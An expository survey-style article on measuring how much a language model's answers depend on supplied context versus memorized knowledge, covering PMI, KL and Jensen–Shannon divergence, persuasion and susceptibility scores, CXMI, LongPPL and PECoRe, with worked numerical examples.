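# Comparing language model outputs with and without context to separate memorized from supplied knowledge

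## What is being compared when a model is run with and without its context?

A large language model can draw an answer from its trained weights or from its context, the text that accompanies the question. The source is rarely clear from the answer alone. One way to identify it is to run the model on the same question twice, once with the full context and once with the context removed, shortened or changed, and compare the outputs.

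Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. The model answers Paris whether its context is "The capital of France is Paris" or "Snow melted slowly on the hills", so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the context. Test scores have the same limitation, because a model can answer a question correctly without using the document in its prompt, as Xia (2026) observes in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*.

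### Probabilities, logits and two kinds of knowledge

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses the example "The capital of Hungary is", after which much of the probability is likely to fall on "Budapest". To produce a longer text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

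The model's last layer does not output probabilities directly. It gives each token y a real number z(y), the logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits:

p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(y′)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which makes logits a convenient scale for comparing runs.

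Parametric knowledge, usually shortened to "memory", is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. Contextual knowledge is what the prompt supplies. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes the roles of the two as "ambiguous and opaque". Both terms use "knowledge" loosely, since either source can be false.

Memorized and supplied knowledge commonly meet in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, built a small RAG system. It turns the question and a collection of passages into vectors, finds the three passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with an instruction to answer only from them. RAG is useful because the documents can be newer than the model's training data. But retrieval doesn't change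 the model's weights, so they still hold the old fact when a new document is added to the prompt.

### One question, two runs

Both runs use the same model weights and the same question x, but only the full-context run includes the context c. The full-context run gives the distribution p_full(y) = p(y | x, c). The no-context run, also called closed-book answering, gives p_none(y) = p(y | x).

When an answer has more than one token, the comparison at step t is between p(y_t | x, c, y_<t) and p(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_<t is the answer so far. Both runs must receive the same y_<t. Otherwise they drift into different sentences, and their next-token probabilities are no longer comparable. The alternative is to let each run finish its own answer and compare the two texts, which is cruder but works when a provider does not release full probabilities.

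Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, supply an example that is worth keeping in view. They gave LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model predicted "Two". (Three is still the right count. Argentina reached the final again in July 2026 and lost it 1-0, as PBS News reported in *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026).) The following probabilities for that question are invented, and treat each answer as a single token:

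| Answer | Without the document (p_none) | With the document (p_full) |
|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "three" | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The document quadrupled the probability of "three", but greedy decoding prints "two" in both runs, so comparing only the printed answers would miss the effect. The odds of "two" against "three" fell from 8:1 to 5:4, and the gap between their logits shrank from about 2.08 to 0.22.

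*Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) gives an example dialogue in which a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, is asked for her name again, and begins to reply "My name is". Given only the end of the dialogue, the model ranked "Natasha" 3,358th among possible next tokens, with a probability of 0.0042%. The full dialogue raised that probability about four hundred times, to 1.7%, but "Alex" still ranked first at 1.9%.

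### Ways to degrade the context

The second run is called the degraded-context run, whether the context is removed entirely or degraded in some other way. The main ways to produce it differ in what they leave unchanged.

| Degradation | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|
| Removal of the whole context | The question |
| Truncation to the last stretch of text | The most recent words, in order |
| Shuffling of words or sentences | Which words occur, and so roughly the topic |
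| Deletion of one sentence | Every other sentence, in order |
| Replacement by irrelevant text | The presence of a document, and its length if the experimenter matches it |
| Substitution of the answer | The wording and apparent relevance of the document, apart from the answer |
| Distortion of an image, for models that take pictures | The question, and the picture's coarse layout if the distortion is mild |

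Context can be shuffled mildly or severely. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, demonstrate several versions on a news item about Pierre Vinken joining a company's board. They shuffle all the words, shuffle words only within each group of three, or keep sentences whole and change their order. They also delete words by class, and keeping only the nouns reduces the first sentence to "Pierre Vinken years board director Nov."

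Longpre and colleagues instead change as little of the document as possible. In a passage on the American declaration of war in 1917, they replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" and leave the rest as it was. This method, called entity substitution, differs from every other row of the table because the altered document still supports an answer, but a different one. Deletion can have the same effect by accident. For example, removing "2022" from the Argentina document leaves a document that supports "two".

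The result can depend on how the context is degraded. Fasolino's system answered 83.7% of test questions correctly with no context, but when given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer any of 147 questions. An experimenter who used irrelevant text as the baseline would have concluded that the model had no knowledge of its own on these questions. However, the instructions also differed between the two conditions. Fasolino told the model to answer only from the context when it had passages, but this makes no sense without context, so the closed-book model was told to answer from its own knowledge. The instruction to use only the context probably explains most of the gap. Afendulev and colleagues also gave their models irrelevant facts, but told them to fall back on their own knowledge if the document did not help, and each model gave the expected answer from memory in at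 least 81% of those runs. A pair of runs therefore measures the effect of a document under a particular instruction.

Scrambling a passage or removing much of its content leaves less information and also produces text unlike anything the model met in training, so the model's predictions may get worse for either reason. O'Connor and Andreas separated the two by training a new model on each kind of altered text. Their method measures how much information a model of that type could extract from the altered context if it were used to such input. Running one fixed model twice instead measures how that model behaves, including any effect of the unfamiliar input.

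### Who is right, and who disagrees

The model's memorized knowledge and the supplied context can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) name three of them in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*.

| | Context right | Context wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Agreement: a newer model has learned "three" and reads the correct list | Resistance: the newer model reads a page that omits 2022 |
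| **Memory wrong** | Correction: the older model would answer "two" and reads the correct list | Both wrong: the older model reads a page written in 2020 |

Jiang and colleagues leave out the bottom-right case, which they treat as beyond methods that only reweight the two distributions. If neither run favours the right answer, mixing them can do little to recover it. In the example in that cell, the sources agree, since both lead to "two".

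Correction and resistance are hard to tell apart. In both cases, the output with full context differs from the output without context, and the size of the difference doesn't show whether the context or the model's memorized knowledge is right. Experimenters can distinguish the two cases because they have the reference answer, which a system answering a user's question lacks.

The same question can also fall into different cells for different models, so the questions need sorting separately for each model. Jiang and colleagues ask every question in three phrasings without context. They count the model's memory as right if all three answers match the reference and as wrong if all three miss, and they drop the rest as uncertain. Skipping this step can lead to badly mistaken conclusions. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small, older models almost never gave the true author of a book when the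 prompt named a false one. This looks like faithful reading, but the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters also got none of the authors right without the false statement, so the context had no memory to override.

A knowledge conflict, in the sense that matters for these comparisons, is a case in which the context contradicts what the model would answer without it. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field, place this among three kinds:

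- **Context against memory.** Xu and colleagues trace it to two main causes, memory that has gone out of date and misinformation in the documents. Fouilhé and colleagues give a fresh instance of the first: that Argentina are world champions was true from 2022 until the 2026 final, and a model trained in between may go on stating it.
- **Document against document.** Two retrieved pages disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) assembles 5,781 samples of such disagreements, and reports that models tend to favour whichever evidence comes earlier.
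- **Memory against itself.** The model gives different answers to similar questions, which *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes mainly to contradictions in the training data.

This section covers conflicts between context and memory, because removing the document exposes them. Other kinds of conflict still affect the comparison. For example, if a model's memory is inconsistent, its answer without the context depends on how the question is asked.

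Clean conflicts between memorized and supplied knowledge are also less common than the volume of research might suggest. Augenstein's (2025) keynote lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that they are rare in documents that real searches return, and that synthetic datasets exaggerate their importance. Most experimenters create the conflicts themselves, so their results show how a model handles a conflict but provide little evidence of how often conflicts occur.

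### Measuring and steering

People compare the two runs for two purposes. One is to measure how far a model relies on a source. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, did this for fifteen systems. They first collected each model's closed-book answers. Then they supplied a passage supporting the right answer, and separately the same passage with one assertion edited to support a wrong one. Among questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had answered correctly closed-book, it switched to the planted answer 20.4% of the time under a prompt that made the documents the primary authority, and 7.9% of the time under one that let prior knowledge override them. (Both figures are for trivia questions with the edit near the start of the passage.)

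Xia adds another comparison run, in which the model sees only the sentences that support the answer. If the model succeeds there but fails with the full document, it has trouble finding or using the evidence within a long text. Xia describes these comparisons as measurements of behaviour, which do not identify the hidden computation behind any single answer.

The other purpose is to change the output. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced with the Argentina example, boosts tokens that the document made more probable. Coherence boosting does much the same, but uses a truncated context instead of no context. Measurement can be done after an answer is finished, but changing the output requires both distributions at every token, so the model has to be run a second time throughout generation.

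## How is the effect of the context on an answer measured?

In the World Cup example, the document raised the probability of "three" from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowered that of "two" from 0.8 to 0.5, but the printed answer stayed the same. Several measures reduce such a pair of distributions to a number, either by tracking one chosen answer or by adding up the change over all answers. Only the first kind can show whether the document helped.

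### The change in one answer

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the change that the context makes in an answer's log-probability:

PMI(y) = log p_full(y) − log p_none(y) = log [p_full(y) / p_none(y)].

For "three" this gives ln(0.4/0.1) = ln 4, about 1.39, and for "two" ln(0.5/0.8), about −0.47. The document made "three" more probable and "two" less probable. These values are in nats because they use natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits. The gap between the two tokens' logits shrank by the difference between the two values, about 1.86.

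PMI depends only on a ratio, so it doesn't show how probable the answer became. The full dialogue raised the probability of "Natasha" by a factor of about four hundred, giving a PMI of about 6.0 nats, far more than for "three", but the resulting probability was only 1.7%. Subtracting the probability without context from the probability with it reverses the ranking, giving 0.017 for "Natasha" and 0.30 for "three". This difference is a better guide to what the model will print, though the ratio is better at detecting a faint influence.

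The PMI of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' values, so it tends to grow with length. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore averages log-probabilities over tokens. It also measures how much more likely the model becomes to repeat a sentence placed in the prompt, separately from how that sentence changes the probability of some other response. If the answer's words occur in the document, a high PMI can come from repetition alone. The Argentina document lists years but doesn't state how many there are, so repetition probably doesn't explain the rise in the probability of "three".

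### The change in the whole distribution

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the PMI over all answers, weighting each by its probability in the full-context run:

KL(p_full ‖ p_none) = Σ p_full(y) log [p_full(y) / p_none(y)].

In the example this is 0.5 × (−0.47) + 0.4 × 1.39 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.32 nats. The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The order matters, and exchanging the two runs gives about 0.24. The divergence has no upper limit. If the no-context probability of "three" had been one in a million, the term for "three" alone would be about 5.2 nats, so an unreliable estimate of a tiny probability can dominate the result.

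The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each run with their midpoint, M = (p_full + p_none) / 2:

JS = ½ KL(p_full ‖ M) + ½ KL(p_none ‖ M).

Here M gives "two" 0.65, "three" 0.25 and everything else 0.1. The two KL terms are about 0.057 and 0.074, so the divergence is about 0.066 nats, or 0.095 bits. It stays the same if the two runs are swapped, and it can't exceed one bit. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses this divergence as a persuasion score to compare a model's beliefs before and after it reads an argument.

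Both divergences measure how large a change is, not whether it is an improvement. The table below compares the running example with the reverse case, in which a newer model already assigns "three" a probability of 0.8 and is then given a page that omits the 2022 win.

| | Older model, correct list | Newer model, page omitting 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "three" | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
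| Probability of "two" | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| PMI of "three" | 1.39 | −0.47 |
| PMI of "two" | −0.47 | 1.39 |
| p_full − p_none for "three" | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.066 | 0.066 |

The list corrected the older model and the incomplete page misled the newer one, but the divergences are the same. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) make this objection to KL-based scores in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* and propose a targeted persuasion score. The experimenter names a target answer and sets a penalty for moving probability from one answer to another. The score is the smallest total penalty for turning p_none into the target, minus the smallest total penalty for turning p_full into it. In its simplest form, this is p_full − p_none for the target answer, which is the fifth row of the table.

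Weighting wrong answers by their distance from the target is useful when some are closer than others. Suppose a model rates a film 2 out of 9, then reads a favourable review and rates it 7, with full confidence both times. If the target is 9, the simplest score is zero, because 9 gained no probability. A score based on how much closer the rating moved to the target, divided by 9, is 7/9 − 2/9, or about 0.56. Nguyen and colleagues used this version on prompts with nine positive reviews and one negative one. For Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle, a pattern that the printed ratings did not show. The method needs a finite list of possible answers, and a positive score indicates improvement only if the target is the right answer.

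### Persuasive contexts and susceptible questions

A single KL value describes one document and one question. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, built two scores from it, one for how strongly a context changes the answers to a question, and one for how easily contexts in general change them. For a context c, a question q and the answer A, the persuasion score is

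ψ(c, q) = KL( p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q) ),

and the susceptibility score is its average over contexts,

χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q).

The susceptibility score equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. This holds because p(A | q) is the model's answer distribution averaged over all the contexts, not its answer distribution for a prompt without context.

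This reference gives odd results when there are few contexts. Suppose there are only two equally likely contexts, the Argentina list and an irrelevant text that leaves the answer as it was without any document. The reference is then the midpoint M, and the susceptibility score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.066 nats. The list gets a persuasion score of 0.057 and the irrelevant text 0.074, so the text with no effect counts as more persuasive. The problem should be small in the experiments of Du and colleagues, who used 600 contexts for each question. Only six of these mentioned the person or place the question was about, so the average should be close to what irrelevant text produces.

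The questions covered 122 relations, such as "capital" and "highest point", from YAGO, a database of facts about entities. For each relation, Du and colleagues used 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented. They divided the 600 contexts per relation equally among plain statements ("The capital of X is Y"), emphatic ones with "definitely", and negated ones. Each question had two open-ended forms and two yes–no forms. They tested six models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

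In one validity test, Du and colleagues had the 6.9-billion-parameter model write its answers, then compared the persuasion scores of contexts whose answer it adopted with those of contexts that left its original answer in place. The first group scored significantly higher for 59% of open queries but only 34% of yes–no queries, a weak result for a score meant to measure persuasion.

Du and colleagues suggest that single words may be responsible. For example, "not" in the context may raise the probability of "No" whatever the question. They also point out that the original answer to every yes–no question was "Yes", and that a context may have made the model more confident in it. In an invented example, a context that raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.95 gives a KL divergence of 0.33 nats from the original distribution. That score is about four times the 0.08 nats for a context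 that flips the answer by lowering "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.4.

Other tests had better results. Contexts that mentioned the entity scored significantly higher than those that didn't for 95–100% of open queries and 83–100% of yes–no queries, depending on the model. Negated statements differed in persuasiveness from plain ones for most queries, but were more persuasive for some and less for others.

Du and colleagues expected context to influence a model's answers less, and susceptibility scores therefore to be lower, for entities that appeared in its training data. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores were significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 open queries and 61 of the 122 yes–no queries. Scores also fell as an entity and its answer occurred together more often in the training data, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. The highest scores were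 lower for entities with a high memorization ratio, which is the share of conflicts in which the model keeps its original answer.

### Answers longer than one token

The formulas above sum over every possible answer, and a language model can write infinitely many. Du and colleagues therefore used only the distribution of the next token, as Nguyen and colleagues did later. This can distinguish "two" from "three", but not "New York" from "New Delhi" if both start with the same token. The measured effect could then be close to zero even though the document changed the answer.

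The usual alternative is to sample whole answers from the full-context run and average log(p_full / p_none) over them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that this estimate is right on average but very noisy, and can even be negative, although KL divergence never is. In the running example, half of all single samples would be "two", and each would give an estimate of −0.47 when the true value is 0.32.

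Amini and colleagues also sample answers, but at every position in an answer they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then add up the results. For the single-token World Cup answer, this gives 0.32 every time. For longer answers, the estimate still varies with the sample, but they prove that its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate. They tested the method by comparing GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning rather than comparing two prompts, but the calculation is the same. It requires the full next-token distribution from both runs.

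### Averages over many texts

Document-level machine translation systems can read the sentences before the one they are translating, and researchers needed to know whether the systems used this context at all. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the sentence "It always welcomes the misguided lamb" follows one about the Church. The German word for church is feminine, so "it" should become "sie", but a system with access to the earlier sentence still wrote "es".

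Fernandes and colleagues measure the use of context with conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). For N sentences x, each with context c and a human translation y, it is approximately

CXMI ≈ (1/N) Σ log [ p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ].

Fernandes and colleagues measure the effect of context on translation as the average pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the context and the reference translations. Unlike a KL divergence, this average can be negative. A positive value means that the context made the human translations more probable on average. They use one model, trained with varying amounts of context, for the runs with and without context. With two separate models, a difference in architecture or training could be mistaken for an effect of the context.

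In their English–German experiments, the first sentence of context brought the largest gain. Further sentences added less, and more context in the source language sometimes lowered the score. They also checked CXMI against tests in which the model must choose between a correct and an incorrect translation. A sentence's CXMI value correlated only modestly with whether context turned a wrong choice into a right one. The correlation was about 0.37 for German pronouns, about 0.32 for French pronouns, and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French.

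The average can also hide opposite effects. If a model were given equal numbers of questions like those in the two columns of the table above, its CXMI would be (1.39 − 0.47) / 2, or about 0.46 nats. This looks like a general benefit, although the context made the right answer less probable in half the cases. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies the same quantity to single sentences and words, where it is a PMI. Across 14 language pairs, the paper uses words with high values to identify constructions that depend on earlier sentences, such as pronouns, verb forms and the choice between formal and informal "you".

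### Scoring answer choices

The no-context run can also correct for answers that are likely or unlikely under any prompt. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may assign most of its probability to "bathtub", which is right but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" gets little probability because the phrase is rare, so a worse option with a more common name can score higher.

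Holtzman and colleagues therefore divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:", and choose the option with the highest ratio. This is PMI with the question as the context. They use the neutral phrase because models gave erratic probabilities to answers with no text before them.

They use the unfinished sentence "The bar closed because" to explain why the division helps. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30 AM" are about equally good endings, but GPT-3 gave them log-probabilities of about −16 and −20. When they reversed the order, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 after either explanation. PMI is symmetric in principle, so it approximates this fairer comparison without rewriting the question.

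PMI scoring gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model. On a set of elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% when choosing the most probable option and 58.0% with PMI scoring. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, PMI scoring lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. Holtzman and colleagues think the wrong options there are odd in themselves, and that dividing by an option's own probability removes that clue.

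Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that the benefit of PMI scoring depends on the prompt and the model. It improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options. For the two strongest models they tested, both trained to follow instructions, it generally lowered accuracy, and they recommend listing the options and not using PMI scoring. They also identify a bias in PMI scoring against answers that fit many questions, which have a high baseline probability and therefore a low PMI.

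On the World Cup question, PMI scoring correctly selects "three" for the older model. For the newer model with the incomplete page, it selects "two", even though that model still assigns "three" a higher probability. Decoding methods that use the same ratio can produce the same error.

Competition between spellings affects the other measures too. For example, the 0.1 for "anything else" in the full-context run might all be for the digit "3". The model would then give each count a total probability of 0.5, and a PMI for the word "three" would measure only part of the change.

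### When the interface returns only text

When only the text of the answers is available, the simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes when the context changes. Studies of knowledge conflicts often use a related score, the exact match or accuracy of the answer given with the full context. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that such scores measure how often a model follows its context, but not which parts of the input influenced it.

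If the correct answers are known, flips can show whether context made an answer right or wrong. *HealthContradict* (2025), which covers medical questions, defines two failures. Over-reliance on parametric knowledge is the share of questions answered wrongly without context that the model still gets wrong with a correct document. Vulnerability to misleading context is how often a model that was right without context becomes wrong after reading an incorrect document. These rates separate failures to correct a wrong answer from failures to resist a wrong document, which a single flip rate would mix.

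An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three frontier models on puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which supply all the example sentences needed to work out an unfamiliar language. When examples that a question depended on were removed, the models often still answered correctly, and they rarely abstained even though they were instructed to do so when information was missing. They might have remembered the puzzle or known the language, or they might have inferred the missing rule from what was left.

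Repeated sampling can show some effects of the context that a single answer would miss. If an experimenter draws 100 answers from each run of the World Cup example, "three" should appear about 10 times without the document and 40 times with it. The difference between the two proportions estimates p_full − p_none, with a standard error of about 0.06. PMI needs more samples because it is sensitive to the smaller count. With only ten answers per run, there is a 35% chance that "three" never appears in the no-context run, which makes the estimated PMI infinite or undefined. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite in such cases.

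Sampled answers also disagree by chance, so a flip rate needs a baseline. If "anything else" counts as one answer, two answers drawn with the document match 42% of the time and two drawn without it match 66% of the time, an average of 54%. An answer drawn with the document matches one drawn without it 45% of the time. The document appears to have an effect because 45% is lower than 54%, but the 55% disagreement would overstate that effect if it were read without the baseline.

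*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) estimates mutual information from the words that models choose. It varies features of the preceding text, such as the gender of a pronoun, and measures how much information each feature carries about the pronoun the model uses next. This measure resembles the susceptibility score but uses a small set of possible words instead of a full distribution.

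Changes in what a model states may not carry over to what it does. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, on coding and web research. Agents that more often changed their stated position after a persuasive message did not reliably show larger changes in their later behaviour.

Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) split each response into single facts and used an automatic classifier to test whether the context implied each one. They counted the implied facts as contextual knowledge and the rest as parametric. With longer contexts, the facts in nine models' responses were on average about two-thirds contextual and one-third parametric.

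This method measures overlap between the response and the document, which can differ from the document's influence on the response. In one example, the context states that the Boeing 717 has two engines, and GPT-4o repeats it. The method labels this fact as contextual, although the model could well have stated it without the document. Tao and colleagues chose Wikipedia as their source because it is widely used in training, and the models produced similar content without any context. The other label is also uncertain, because the model may have invented a fact that is missing from the document rather than remembered it. Counting how often each fact appears in repeated responses with and without the document would give a better estimate of the document's influence.

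## Which part of the context did the answer depend on?

Removing the whole document shows how much it affected the answer, but not which sentences mattered or whether they did anything beyond indicating the topic. To find out, researchers remove or scramble part of the context and measure how much of the effect remains.

### Words, word order and topic

O'Connor and Andreas express the damage from each alteration as a fraction. Their models predicted the next token of Wikipedia articles from the text just before it and, in some conditions, a further 512 tokens of earlier text, either intact or altered. Let L be a model's loss, the average negative log-probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The ablated information is

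(L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full).

Ablated information is the fraction of the earlier text's benefit that altering the text removes. Suppose the earlier text lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.90 nats, and scrambling it raises the loss to 2.94. The ablated information is then 0.04/0.10, or 40%.

O'Connor and Andreas trained a separate model from scratch for each alteration, using the GPT-2 architecture and about 103 million words. They measured the loss at mid range, up to 256 tokens after the altered text, and at long range, 256 to 512 tokens after it.

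| Alteration of the earlier text | Information removed, mid range | Information removed, long range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Cut into groups of three words and shuffle the groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the groups of three only within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
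| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the article | 55% | 69% |

Scrambling removed less information when neighbouring words stayed close together. Shuffling words within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", but it removed only 14% of the information at mid range. The last row shows a test of whether distant text merely indicates the topic. Replacing the text with an older stretch of the same article, which usually has the same topic, removed more than half of the information. Keeping only the nouns removed much less, 20% at mid range, and keeping the verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%.

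The long-range percentages are fractions of a small quantity. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 4%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.04 nats per token. At long range, models given only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the earlier text predicted better than models given all of it. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text gave their models less to overfit.

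Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) had altered the context of a model that was already trained, which takes less compute than retraining. When O'Connor and Andreas tried this, word deletions that had removed almost no usable information from the retrained models raised the loss considerably, because the model had never been trained on text with those words missing. Shuffling words within groups of three did little damage under either method.

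The attribution methods below are meant to explain an answer that one particular model gave, so they also keep the model fixed and alter its input. Unfamiliar input can therefore distort their scores too. Most of them delete whole sentences, which at least leaves ordinary sentences behind.

### Which tokens needed distant text

An average over all tokens also hides the few that depend heavily on the context. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, give an example from a retrieval test. A long list assigns a number to each named line, and the model must report the number for the line "tender-clause". Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, so a model could predict that part without seeing the list. Only the number, 45129, has to come from the list.

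To find such tokens in ordinary text, Fang and colleagues compare two predictions of each token x_t:

gain(x_t) = log p(x_t | all earlier text) − log p(x_t | last K tokens).

A token's gain is its PMI with the distant text, given the nearby text. A token is called a key token if its gain is large and its probability with the full text is also reasonably high. The probability condition excludes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full text. On the retrieval test, where the answer tokens are known, classifying tokens as answer or non-answer by gain alone was about 86% accurate, and using both conditions raised the accuracy to 98.2%.

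*Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) requires a gain of more than 2 nats and a log-probability above −2. In other words, the distant text must make the token at least 7.4 times as probable and bring its probability to at least 13.5%. In the dialogue where the speaker is asked to repeat her name, "Natasha" would meet the first condition, with a gain of about 6.0 nats, but not the second, because its probability is only 1.7%.

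LongPPL is perplexity computed only on key tokens, which a strong reference model selects once for all the models under test. Fang and colleagues computed it for nine models on US government reports and compared it with their scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a useful metric should correlate negatively with the scores. LongPPL's correlations were −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84, while those of ordinary perplexity on the same reports were −0.18, 0.24 and 0.27. Nine models is a small sample, but *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) likewise found that training loss tracked long-context ability poorly.

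Estimates of how many tokens need distant text vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things:

- Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of tokens in the government reports had a gain above 2.
- *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used a local window of 4,096 tokens on 10,000 such reports. Key tokens made up 1.42% of the total. Another 25.20% were easy to predict with the full text but slightly or substantially easier with the local window alone.
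- *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counted any improvement, however small. In almost all settings, doubling the context improved the predictions of more than 40% of tokens, and more tokens improved than got worse.
- Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text from which a model could confidently predict the actual next token. For 75–80% of the positions they tested, the last 96 tokens were enough.

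These results are compatible, because distant text can slightly improve many predictions while being indispensable for only a few. Vakilian and colleagues also kept only positions where the model confidently predicted the right token, so their estimate leaves out the hardest cases.

Vakilian and colleagues then changed the criterion from the top token to the whole distribution. A short context counted as sufficient only if the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its distribution and the full-context distribution was at most 0.2. Under this rule, more tokens needed a long context, and a limit of 0.1 raised the requirement further. In the World Cup example, the square root is about 0.26, so the document counts as necessary even though both runs print "two".

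LongPPL has practical limits. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores sometimes become extremely large. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried LongPPL on short written-out reasoning and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. Short texts contain little distant context to measure. The results also depend on the reference model, since one model may have memorized a token that another can predict only from the distant text.

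The gain can also guide training. Fang and colleagues weighted each token by p(x_t | all earlier text) / p(x_t | last K tokens), capped at a maximum, and accuracy on the retrieval test rose by as much as 22%. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) also start from the idea that training should weight tokens unequally because they need very different amounts of context.

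### From output tokens back to the context

LongPPL scores text that people have already written. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, apply a similar comparison to a model's own output, and then trace each context-dependent token back to words in the context. Their method, PECoRe, works as follows:

1. The model translates a sentence with the preceding sentences available.
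2. A no-context run receives the same translation, one token at a time, and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. PECoRe flags the tokens where the two distributions differ most, for instance those more than one standard deviation above the average for the sentence.
4. For each flagged token, it computes how sensitive the difference is to small changes in the numerical representation of each context word. The words with the highest sensitivity are the proposed cues.

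In one example, a model with context writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", with the feminine "they". Without context it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", which differs in both pronoun and word order. PECoRe starts the no-context run with "Sont-" and compares the next token, which separates the change in pronoun from the change in word order.

Sarti and colleagues tested the method on 650 English–French translations in which people had marked the context-dependent words and the cues that determined their translation. KL divergence identified the context-dependent words at least as well as measures based only on the probability of the chosen token. Measuring the context's share of the model's total sensitivity worked poorly. A model can be sensitive to its context in general without the context determining a particular word.

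Many correct translations did not need the context. On one test set, the best model translated the ambiguous pronoun correctly 83% of the time, but only 58% of its translations were right with context and wrong without it. The other 25% were right either way, and in these the correct pronoun often matched the model's default, such as the masculine form.

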